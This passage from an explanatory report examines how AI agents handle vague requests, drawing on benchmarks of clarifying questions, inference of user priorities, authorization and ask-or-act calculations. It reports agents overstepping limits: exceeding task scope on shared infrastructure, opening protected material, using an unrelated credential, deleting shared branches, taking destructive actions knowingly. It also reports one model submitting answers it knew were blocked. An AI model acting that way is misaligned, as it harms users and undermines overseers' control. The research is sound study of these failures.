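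This result is limited because the team changed only the wording, so an agent that inspected the system before acting would have found the same files and services in both versions. Agents may respond more strongly to real signs that they are on a production machine. The test also compared only two levels, though the difference between them was close to zero in all five combinations.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but clarity of intent and blast radius had less regular effects. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 30.2% of runs when intent was clearest, in 33.9% and 63.1% at the next two levels, and in 49.6% when intent was vaguest. The larger blast radius raised its rate only from 42.0% to 47.1%.

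Ji and colleagues explain the pattern by what the agent can see. If the request leaves out the target, the agent can list the candidates and ask which one the user means. If the intention is very vague, the agent has nothing specific to ask about. If the task is dangerous, the agent can see that a mistake would be harmful, but not which fact to ask the user for. This explanation fits the figures, but the team did not test it directly, for instance by offering agents a ready-made question about the danger.

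If the explanation is right, agents will seldom ask about cost or latency unprompted. An agent can use a command to list four branches that might be "the old one", but not to list the amounts a user might pay for a faster checkout page. It would have to create the alternatives itself before asking, perhaps by pricing two sizes of server.

Stronger models may recognise danger and still act. In its June 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Warning such a model that an operation is dangerous would have given it no new information.

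### The same model asks more in another harness

The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, but only 10.5% in OpenCode. In OpenCode it more often stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run, without finishing the job or telling the user what was missing. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking, and they advise teams to choose a harness that has one.

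The paper's own figures seem to weaken this advice. The model asked three times as many questions in one harness as in the other, but it crossed a boundary about as often in both, in 32.6% of runs in Codex and 32.2% in OpenCode. Safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5% where it asked more. On balance, the extra questions replaced plans and correct actions rather than harmful ones. Other differences between the harnesses may explain some of this. Still, a team that wants fewer accidents should check when its agent asks as well as how often.

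### Overreach on shared systems

Agents in UnderSpecBench exceeded the scope of the job much more often on some types of system than on others. They did so in 14.4 to 37.6% of runs on seven of the nine types, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring.

These two groups contain the tasks that come closest to tradeoffs between cost, latency and data. They include sending more traffic to a new release, pausing the automatic scaling of a queue, raising a processor quota and shortening how long a system keeps its debugging logs. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the systems. An agent that deletes the wrong branch in a repository loses one branch, but routing rules, quotas and retention periods govern many services at once, so a careless edit reaches services that the user never mentioned.

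That is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two groups against seven, and the imitation tools were probably concentrated in those two. The 77.2% figure is especially uncertain because Ji and colleagues list seven task families in that group but mention only three when they discuss their study's limits.

Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and all three models in the study are now behind the leading ones. The patterns in the results are therefore more likely to hold for newer models than the exact percentages are. The scoring accepts only one correct action per task, so a sensible alternative may occasionally count as a violation. In a company, an agent would also have colleagues, old tickets and approval steps to help it identify the right object.

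### AM-Bench: a rule that nobody mentioned

UnderSpecBench leaves out the action or the object. AM-Bench (Huang et al., October 2026) also leaves out the rules, so it is the closest measured case to an unstated budget.

The team adapted 48 tasks, including setting folder permissions, creating cloud storage and scheduling meetings. It tested five fairly recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in four harnesses and ran each combination three times, for 20,160 runs in total. Each task had one complete request and six weaker versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Most of the constraints were access rules, such as a ban on opening protected profiles. The team scored every run against the rules in the complete request, even when the agent hadn't seen them.

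| What the request left unclear | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Did both | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Agents without a goal mostly failed to finish, and they asked for one in nearly a third of runs. Agents without the rules finished slightly more often than agents with the complete request, but none of their 2,880 runs both finished the task and obeyed the rules. They asked for information or permission in only 4.9% of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, asked in 32 to 38% of runs across harnesses when the goal was missing. When the rules were missing, it asked in about 1% of runs in three of the harnesses and 9.7% in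 the fourth, OpenClaw.

An agent notices a missing goal because it can't get far without one, but a missing rule or an unstated budget doesn't stop the work. Each command still succeeds, so the agent never needs to ask the user. The agent on DN42 could rent five large machines without knowing what its user was willing to spend, because AWS accepted the order.

The user may see nothing wrong with the result either. In one AM-Bench task, agents wrote a report from a website's access logs. DeepSeek V4 Pro's twelve reports, produced in two harnesses and with two versions of the request, were byte-for-byte identical, even though the agent had opened internal profiles and secret security material in only some of the runs.

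The zero in the table partly reflects the test's design. In one example, the complete request asks for three meeting times and forbids the agent to open protected profiles or validation packets. The version without constraints drops this ban and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". The tool descriptions in this version also no longer mention credentials. An agent that follows this instruction is hardly reckless, and it has little reason to ask permission.

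The ambiguous version is a fairer test. It still forbids the agent from retrieving clearly secret material, but the tool descriptions present the profile and the packet as part of the submission process. The agent has conflicting signals and a good reason to ask which one to follow. Across all tasks with ambiguous constraints, agents obeyed the rules in 46.6% of runs and asked in 5.8%.

Nobody replied to the questions in AM-Bench. To estimate how much replies might have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that included a question with the same agent's average result on the complete request. The estimated share of runs that finished and obeyed the rules rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Even perfect answers can't help much if the agent asks in only one run out of twenty. The estimate is also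 generous because it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking.

An access rule differs from a budget in ways that could matter. An agent either opens a protected file or doesn't, whereas spending is a matter of degree. Agents might also handle unstated budgets better than these figures suggest, because any competent agent knows that somebody pays for a server but may have no idea that a particular profile is off limits. On the other hand, a protected file's name or contents often show that it is protected, while a server that is too expensive for its user looks like any other server.

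### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

In AM-Bench and UnderSpecBench, the request itself is missing information. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), most of the gaps are hidden deeper in the task. The team, from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations for AI models, took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that strong models could already handle. Trained annotators then added three to five gaps, called "blockers", to each.

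A blocker is information that the annotators removed, made vague or contradicted. One database question is about the number of "quick pit stops" in motor racing but doesn't define "quick". Another refers to countries in the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries those are. A third is about statistics on schools in northern California but names southern ones. Every blocker has exactly one right answer, which the agent cannot find or guess. To check this, the team kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking questions and at least one model usually solved it when given all the answers.

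Many blockers become visible only after the agent has started. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database questions but not the databases, it asked about 11% of the blockers. With access to the databases, it asked about 61%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would miss most of these blockers. It would also have missed the ones at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, where the trouble began with a failed deletion and a mismatched password.

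The agent asks by calling a tool. Behind the tool, a language model compares the question with the list of blockers. It returns the stored answer if the question matches one, and otherwise the words "irrelevant question". The team then scores the questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

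An agent that asks about everything gets a low score under this formula. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

In their revised results, Elfeki and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database questions in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. On the software tasks, its score fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% on databases and from 67.3% to 2.0% on software.

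An agent that resolves most blockers can still fail most tasks if each task has several, which helps explain these collapses. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each blocker, independently of the others. It will resolve all four in a typical database task only 14% of the time, and will do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved.

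When OpenAI's models failed, they usually carried on with a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes noticed and carried on anyway. In 45% of the failures that the team classed as alignment problems, it explicitly acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer.

Every task in HiL-Bench contains a gap, so the test cannot show whether an agent proceeds without asking questions when a request is clear. An earlier study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), did examine this. It used shortened versions of 500 software problem reports, with a language model that had the full report playing the user. Models asked questions only when the prompt instructed them to. When the prompt required questions, models solved up to 74% more of the shortened problems than without asking. Most models were poor at telling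 vague reports from clear ones, but Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished them correctly 89% of the time.

### The current leading models

HiL-Bench is the only one of these tests with published results for the models that lead the field at the end of 2026. In early December, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. GPT-6 Astra had 65.32, Gemini 4 Argon 62.00 and Claude Opus 5.5 59.00. The score appears to be the percentage of tasks a model solves in at least one of three attempts.

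This is a large improvement in eight months, though somewhat smaller than it looks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 24% of all tasks in the original study but scores 38.33 in the December ranking, so the test conditions have probably changed. Comparing scores within the ranking is safer. Anthropic's best score there has doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's has risen from 4.33 for GPT-5.3-Codex to 68.00 for GPT-6.1 Terra. The best models no longer fit the original paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of its ability when it has to ask.

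According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 still scores much lower on HiL-Bench (57.00) than on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of software work with complete instructions, where it solves 99.4% of the tasks. The two tests use different tasks and harnesses, so the 42-point difference is only a rough indication of how much worse the model does when it has to discover what it doesn't know.

The conditions of HiL-Bench also favour the agent. The prompt says that a knowledgeable person is available and tells the agent to ask when it can't find something out. The answer arrives at once and is always right, whereas an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. Allowing three attempts is reasonable for a database query that only reads data, but further attempts don't help an agent that has already deleted the wrong volume.

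UnderSpecBench and AM-Bench have no comparable results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the progress on HiL-Bench extends to operations work. HiL-Bench's blockers stop an agent from producing a correct answer, but an agent can finish an operations task without knowing about an unstated budget or access rule.

### One right answer for every user

None of the four tests varies how the user weighs cost, latency and data risk. Ji and colleagues define one safe action for each task, and Huang and colleagues score every run against the same set of rules. Elfeki and colleagues reject any blocker that lacks a single exact answer, which excludes most questions about priorities. If a user has never considered how much a millisecond is worth, the tool has no stored answer to return.

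A second server for the checkout page can be useful to one user and a waste of money for another. A test that accepts only one action would have to score the agent incorrectly for one of them or leave the server out of the scoring. To measure how well an agent judges priorities, researchers would have to keep the request and the system the same and change the user, so that buying the server earns credit for one user and loses it for another.

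## Reading the priorities the user has already revealed

An agent can often work out how its users weigh cost, speed and data risk without interrupting anyone, because teams reveal their priorities in documents, tickets and settings it can already read.

The agent should start from the choice it faces. If that choice is between occasional one-minute restarts and $100 a month for more memory, it needs to know only how the team weighs short outages against that sum. It then works through the relevant sources from most to least reliable, noting who wrote each one, when, and for which system. It can stop as soon as the evidence clearly favours one option. If two good sources conflict, such as an SLO that requires the extra memory and a monthly budget with $40 left, more reading won't help, and someone responsible for both has to decide.

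Agents are not yet reliable at this kind of search. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks in which the request left out something the agent could discover by exploring its environment. For instance, a user who asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space doesn't expect to lose files that have no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. The test somewhat overstates the problem because it excludes any scenario that all the models passed. Newer models may also do better.

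### Which evidence to trust first

The best evidence of a user's priorities is a written decision about the same tradeoff, made deliberately by someone with the authority to make it. The less a source resembles such a decision, the less weight the agent should give it.

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written SLOs and budgets | How slow, how unreliable and how expensive the service may be | Out of date, or a guess from the start |
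| Quotas and policies | Limits on spending, access or deletion | A limit is no wish to go up to it, and many quotas are the cloud provider's defaults |
| Runbooks (instructions for known problems) and incident reviews | What the team gave up last time, and whether it regretted it | Written for one kind of failure |
| Past approvals and refusals | How the user reacted to a real choice | Approval by habit; changed circumstances |
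| Present configuration | What the team pays for and puts up with | Defaults, leftovers and mistakes |
| What similar companies do | A starting point when there is nothing else | Other companies have other priorities |

The order is a rule of thumb. For example, a user's refusal last week to touch a particular database should outweigh a three-year-old policy on databases in general. Even written targets vary in how much evidence supports them. Google's *Example SLO Document* advises teams to record when there is little, so that later readers can allow for it.

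Incident reviews are especially useful for data risk, where many teams have no written target. If a team concludes in a review that its engineers should have taken the shop offline an hour earlier to protect its orders, it has ranked data above uptime in a real case.

An agent can usually learn more about a user's priorities from refusals than from approvals. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. If a user approves nearly everything, their approval of one more restart says little about their priorities. Approval of a plan is better evidence, because users do reject plans.

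Other companies' habits come last because priorities can differ widely even within one company. Google built AdWords so that its ads would not slow down web search. AdSense, which places ads on other people's websites, can generally be hundreds of milliseconds slower, so Google served it from fewer locations to save money. An agent that copied the AdWords target to AdSense would have spent a lot of money on speed Google had decided it didn't need.

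### Error budgets as an exchange rate

An error budget is the closest thing many teams have to a written tradeoff weight. It sets how many failed requests a company will accept in return for changing its software quickly. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an imaginary game service that receives a million requests in four weeks. A 99.9% target allows 1,000 of them to fail. If a typical release causes 50 failures, the team can make 20 releases before using up the budget. The company has in effect said that it would accept 50 more failures for a twentieth release but not for a twenty-first.

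An agent can use the same arithmetic for a single repair. Over four weeks of steady traffic, a 99.9% target allows about 40 minutes of downtime, so a one-minute restart uses about 2.5% of the budget. If most of the budget is left, the restart is easy to justify. If the team has exceeded the budget, Thurgood's policy halts all changes except security fixes and repairs for the most urgent bugs. The exception for security fixes also suggests that a team with this policy puts security above stability.

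A large unused error budget also matters. Google views an availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", and wants to beat it only slightly, because extra reliability costs money and delays new features. If a company works this way and its target is 99.9%, an agent should not spend $100 a month to raise a service from 99.95% to 99.99%.

The exchange rate is crude. Under a simple on/off rule, failures don't restrict releases until the budget runs out, and then all ordinary releases stop. Google mentions a gentler version in which the team slows its releases as the budget gets low. The rate is also a poor guide to the team's priorities if the team ignores it. Google notes that the scheme relies on reliability engineers having the authority to stop launches. An agent can check whether releases stopped the last time the budget ran out. If they continued as usual, the team cares more about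 new features than its SLO suggests.

An error budget has no dollar figure in it, though the company may have weighed costs when it chose the target. An agent can calculate that a restart would use 2.5% of the budget, but not how much the company would pay to keep that 2.5%.

Error budgets also usually leave out data loss. In Google's example document, the request metrics count only server error codes as failures, so if a shop confirms an order and then loses it, the request still counts as a success. Some companies set a separate limit on data loss, called a recovery point objective, such as no more than the last 15 minutes of orders. Without such a limit, an agent has no reason to read a healthy error budget as tolerance for losing data.

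### What the running system reveals

When nobody has written down their priorities, the system itself may hold some evidence of them. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that people have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the robot can learn their preferences from the arrangement. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a fragile vase on the way. She has been walking around the room for some time and would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it, so the robot should go around it.

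Their algorithm considers many possible sets of preferences and calculates how likely each one was to produce the present state:

P(state | preferences) = sum of P(history | preferences) over all histories that end in that state

It then chooses the preferences that best explain the state. In small simulated worlds, this was enough to protect the vase. The robot also inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice would like more picked. A simpler robot that avoided changing anything also spared the vase, but it would not use up a battery to keep Alice's toy train running. An operations agent that leaves every setting alone can likewise fail to make changes its user wants.

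The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. Its survival there was no evidence of what she wanted, and the robot broke it. Production systems contain many things like this vase, such as a default setting nobody has had a reason to change or a storage volume that no earlier cleanup covered. By contrast, if a team has kept a standby database through three rounds of cost cuts, the agent can be fairly confident that somebody wants it, because the team had a good reason to drop it each time.

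Spare capacity is a harder case. Suppose a team runs ten servers at $0.50 an hour where six would meet its target. With 730 hours in a month, the other four cost $1,460. An agent wants to know whether the team puts speed first or cost first, and begins at 50% for each. It estimates that 60% of speed-first teams would have this much headroom, and 30% of cost-first teams, mostly through neglect. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the team puts speed first:

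(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67

The belief rises from 50% to 67%. This may be enough to break a tie between two cheap options, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the team would rather save the money. The agent also guessed both likelihoods.

The agent can test the speed explanation by calculating what the team would be paying for each millisecond saved. If each server can handle 100 requests a second, 480 arrive each second, and the simple queueing formula holds, six servers respond in 50 milliseconds on average and ten respond in 19. The four extra servers therefore cost about $47 a month per millisecond saved. The tenth server alone saves 2.2 milliseconds for $365 a month, or $166 per millisecond. A trading firm might pay that, but it would be a strange choice for most shops.

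There may be a better explanation for running ten servers when the team needs six. Cloud providers divide a region into zones, which are groups of data centres set up so that a failure in one zone should not take down the others. If the team has put four servers in one zone and three in each of two others, it can lose the largest zone and still have the six it needs. In that case it is paying for uptime, which the agent's calculation left out. The agent would learn more from one command that lists the servers by zone than from a careful estimate of the two likelihoods.

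### When waste looks like preference

The team may also have forgotten about the four servers. Flexera (2026) surveyed more than 750 cloud users and managers, and reported that wasted cloud spending had risen to 29%, the first increase in five years. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why cloud bills can grow faster than companies expect*, points out that this is the respondents' own unaudited estimate for infrastructure and platform spending, and that Flexera sells tools for managing such spending. The true figure could be well above or below 29%. But if customers believe they waste more than a quarter of this money, a team could easily have four spare servers out of ten without intending to. If 50% of cost-first teams would have this much headroom, instead of 30%, the agent's belief that the team puts speed first rises only to 55%.

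More observation of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why formally. It treats behaviour as the product of two hidden things, what a person wants and how well the person plans. Any behaviour can fit any set of wants, given some way of planning. A team with ten servers may value speed and plan well, value money and plan badly, or even dislike speed and get every decision backwards. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last one, because it is about as simple as the first, with both the wants and the planning reversed.

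The result applies to an observer who makes no assumptions about how people plan, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that such assumptions must come from somewhere other than the behaviour. An operations agent can reasonably make some, for example that hardly anyone wants to pay for a machine that does nothing, and that engineers mostly mean what they write in their change logs.

The agent should therefore look for signs that somebody made a decision. Suppose the change log has an entry from November that reads "raised from six to ten, checkout too slow during sale". If that entry is four times as likely from a speed-first team as from a cost-first one, it raises the agent's belief that the team is speed-first from 67% to 89%. The entry would be weaker evidence in June if the sale ended in November, since the team may have meant to go back to six and never did.

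### Learning a user's habits across sessions

An agent that works with the same people for months can also learn from earlier jobs. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding assistants. A user who asks an assistant to "normalize" data may always mean the same one of two standard formulas, and a colleague who had worked with that user would know which. The team simulated users who each had a fixed habit of leaving out certain kinds of information, and generated 600 coding sessions, half of which served as history. In each of the other 300, the assistant could read five finished sessions with the same user before it received a new, ambiguous request. It then had up to eight turns to write code that passed hidden tests.

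On average across 12 models, history raised the share of tasks solved on the first turn by 15.6 percentage points and the share solved at all by 6.8 points, so it mainly reduced questions and failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, going from 24.3% to 60.3% on the first turn.

The team then gave three of the models the same amount of history from other users.

| First-turn success | No history | Other users' history | Same user's history |
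|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

GPT-5.5 gained almost as much from information about other users as about the right one. It had probably learned what this kind of task and simulated user were like, which is useful but isn't the same as knowing the individual user. GLM-5.2 did learn something about the individual, which was worth 12 points.

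The simulated users never changed their minds, so the study can't show what happens when a preference goes out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) examined that problem with simulated conversations lasting up to three months. In the longest set, 37% of the changes to what an assistant should remember were updates or deletions. The four language models and six memory systems it tested frequently reused information the user had already withdrawn. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a subtler case, in which an agent recognised a user's new interest in Indian classical music but still tied its recommendations to an old interest in the Pacific Islands.

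Acting on an outdated preference can be expensive in operations. A start-up that told its agent in March to save every possible dollar may have raised money in June and signed a large customer in July. If the agent still keeps only one backup copy in August to save money, it is following an instruction that may no longer match the company's priorities.

An agent can also remember a preference but fail to act on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected corrections that users had given coding agents in real work, and wrote 19 new tasks where those corrections applied. Six models satisfied 31.6% of the relevant preferences with no reminder, 42.5% with a system that retrieved old corrections, and 55.0% when given all the rules. The best result, 70.1%, came from rules with a stated scope and an explicit test that a checker applied to the agent's work.

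Their design suggests how an operations agent should store what it learns. A useful entry would record that the platform lead asked for cheaper test servers in March, that the request did not cover production, and that it holds until the next budget. "The team prefers low cost" would be too vague. Current instructions should override the entry, as they do in Zhou and colleagues' system. The entry should identify who made the request because a preference can be valid for one person and wrong for a group. Applying one person's preference to a group is another of the errors in *MemSyco-Bench*.

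### A preference is not an authorization

An agent can correctly infer what a user would like and still have no authority to do it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* applies this distinction to the model that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. That model has to decide whether the user authorized an action, "not just an action related to the user's goal". In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent deleted branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only the local copies. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

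The PocketOS agent made the same mistake on a larger scale. Crane wanted a working staging environment, but he had not authorized the agent to use a token from an unrelated file to get one.

The difference between inferring what a user wants and having their permission matters even when the inference is right. First, an agent in the middle of a job tends to read the permission it needs into what the user has said. Anthropic reports that when its reviewer let a dangerous action through, the reviewer had usually recognised the danger but had taken some earlier remark or approval as consent to more than it covered. Second, the user may not own the budget or the data, in which case even perfect knowledge of the user's wishes doesn't settle whether the agent may act.

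If an agent needs permission for every detail its user left out, it defeats the purpose of delegation, because people hand over a job so that they don't have to think of everything. This is a fair criticism of the rule in its strictest form. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, which, read literally, would cover the name of a temporary file. In practice, Anthropic lets agents read files and edit the current project without this review. When the reviewer does block an action, the agent normally looks for a safer way to do the task before anyone has to step in.

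Authorization can also be general and given in advance. Someone who asks for a faster checkout page has authorized the ordinary, harmless steps that the job requires. If they set a budget of $500 a month for it, they have also authorized spending up to that amount. Within those bounds the agent can freely use what it has inferred, because the user delegated the job of choosing well among permitted actions. If it is 67% confident that the team puts speed first, it could spend $100 of the budget on a second server, provided that a guess is good enough and a question isn't worth the interruption. It would have no right to raise the limit to $600 even if it were 99% confident.

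This answers most of the objection, but the agent also has to interpret the authorization, so the boundary is not always clear. If the user had just pasted a list of branches on the shared server, "clean up old branches" would probably have included them. The agent can't avoid inference here, but it can require stronger evidence that the user has permitted an action than that the user would like the result, especially when the effects are hard to undo. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar for their robot. If what it infers about Alice conflicts with what she asked for, it could tell her about the conflict and ask, because otherwise it may do a job she never set.

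A team that has switched off synchronous_commit on its analytics database has accepted that it may lose the last few transactions there in a crash. An agent asked to speed up the orders database might infer, perhaps correctly, that the team would take the same risk again. But the team made that decision about reports it can regenerate, and it has not yet agreed to risk losing customers' orders.

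## Deciding whether to ask or to act

After reading the tickets, targets and change logs, an agent usually has only a probability to work with, such as a 60% chance that the team puts speed first. To decide whether to act or ask, it also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do and how much delay or interruption a question would cause. A fixed rule, such as acting above 65% confidence and asking below it, doesn't account for either. A guess that is good enough for renting a server overnight may be far too weak for signing a year-long contract.

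### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to improve a decision, before subtracting the burden of asking. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. The agent first finds the action with the best average result given its current beliefs. It then considers each answer the user might give, finds the best action for each, and averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is.

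value of information = average result of the best action after the answer − average result of the best action now

The agent should ask if this value exceeds the price of asking.

On average, a truthful answer can't make the decision worse, because the agent can ignore it. But the answer is worth nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever the user said, even when the fact itself matters a lot. In an example from *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent plans a candy maker's blend. A change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about it. Asking about the price of maltose is worthwhile because that price does change the best blend.

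Asking takes the user's time and attention, and things can go wrong while the agent waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the delay with a fixed chance that the person becomes available in each period. If that chance is one in four per hour, the agent should expect to wait four hours and multiply that by the expected harm from each hour of delay.

### A slow checkout at 02:00

Suppose the checkout page slows down at 02:00, while its owner is asleep. Running extra servers until 07:00 would cost $90. Waiting until then would cost the owner $2,000 if they put speed first, and $50 if they put cost first. The agent estimates a 60% chance that they put speed first.

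acting now = $90

waiting = 0.6 × $2,000 + 0.4 × $50 = $1,220

knowing first = 0.6 × $90 + 0.4 × $50 = $74

value of the answer = $90 − $74 = $16

If losing sleep and having a worse working day would amount to a $60 loss for the owner, it isn't worth waking them to ask. The agent should rent the servers and report in the morning what it did and how much it spent.

Delay weakens the case for asking further. If the $1,220 builds up evenly over the five hours, each 15 minutes without extra servers costs $61. An agent that woke the owner and waited 15 minutes before acting would therefore spend $121 on an answer worth $16. Starting the servers before asking would avoid most of the delay cost, but the agent would still spend $60 waking the owner for that $16 answer.

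The 60% is a guess, so it matters how much the result depends on it.

| Chance that the owner puts speed first | Cost of acting | Average cost of waiting | Better without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $90 | $70 | Wait | $19 |
| 2% | $90 | $89 | Wait | $38 |
| 5% | $90 | $148 | Act | $38 |
| 30% | $90 | $635 | Act | $28 |
| 60% | $90 | $1,220 | Act | $16 |
| 90% | $90 | $1,805 | Act | $4 |

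Acting becomes better than waiting at a probability of about 2%. The owner's answer is worth the most at that probability, about $39, so a $60 interruption isn't justified whatever the agent believes about the owner. An agent that had guessed 20% or 90% instead of 60% would have made the same choice.

The answer is worth so little because renting the servers wastes only $40 ($90 minus $50) if the owner puts cost first. If the servers cost $600 instead, the answer would be worth $220 at the same 60% belief, and the agent should wake the owner. Asking becomes the better choice once the servers cost more than $200.

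A less disruptive question can also change the decision. During working hours, a chat message might take $5 worth of the owner's attention. The agent could start the $90 servers, send the message and switch the servers off if the owner objected. If the interruption is valued at $5, the agent should ask unless it is at least 87.5% sure that the owner puts speed first.

### A one-year commitment

Cloud providers offer discounts to customers who commit to a level of spending in advance. Suppose a one-year commitment would be worth $15,000 to the company if the owner wants it and would cost the company $40,000 if they don't, perhaps because they plan to move the system elsewhere in the spring. The agent estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants it.

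committing = 0.7 × $15,000 − 0.3 × $40,000 = −$1,500

declining = $0

knowing first = 0.7 × $15,000 + 0.3 × $0 = $10,500

Without an answer the agent should decline, so the answer is worth $10,500. The agent should clearly ask, even if the owner has to spend an hour looking at plans for next year. Waiting for the answer also costs little, only $41 a day in lost savings at $15,000 a year.

The 65% confidence rule would have got both cases wrong, because the agent should have acted at 60% confidence in the checkout case and should ask at 70% here. Dong and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared their method with confidence thresholds on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess about an animal, so no single threshold suited both. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative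 in 18 of 20 conditions, and needed no tuning.

Real commitments can be about as hard to undo as this one. According to AWS, customers can't modify or cancel its Savings Plans, which give a discount in exchange for a promised hourly spend. However, AWS accepts returns of plans of up to $100 an hour within seven days of purchase and in the same calendar month. A commitment that could lose $40,000 in a year may cost less than $5 an hour, so it could well qualify for a return.

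It is much better for an agent to ask before buying than to buy first and ask afterwards. Buying first would gain a few days of savings at $41 a day, but could cost $40,000 if the agent's message went unread. The return window also shrinks towards the end of the month, and AWS refuses the return if the person requesting it lacks the right permission. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that handing a decision to someone else is most valuable just before an irreversible step, because less can be saved afterwards.

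### Two thresholds instead of one

An agent that can ask needs two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting. Horvitz described this arrangement in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut did nothing at low probabilities, asked at middling ones, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment at high ones. Horvitz calculated the thresholds from the value of each outcome, so they changed with the circumstances. For example, a user in a hurry loses more when a wanted service doesn't appear, so the program should act at a lower probability.

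If a question costs $60, the agent should ask the owner of the one-year commitment whenever it is between 0.4% and 99.85% sure that they want it. In the checkout case, the lower threshold is above the upper one, so the agent should never ask. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, includes a shortcut for the upper threshold. The robot asks when its estimated probability that a question is needed exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mistake. For the commitment, that ratio is $60 divided by $40,000, or 0.15%. For the checkout, it is $60 divided by $40, or 150%, so the agent never asks.

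These calculations assume that the user gives the right answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) also accounts for useless and wrong answers. In its example, a robot that diagnoses its own failures correctly 40% of the time should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. At 80% accuracy it should act, because asking has an expected cost of 4.8 and acting 3.0. The accuracy above which the robot should act falls from 82% to 59% and then 24% as the cost of a question rises from 1 to 3 to 6. At a cost of 10, it should never ask.

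An unreliable answer would lower the value of asking about the commitment, but not by enough to change the decision. If the owner misread the question and answered wrongly one time in five, the answer would still be worth $6,000.

### Assistance games: a shared goal that only the user knows

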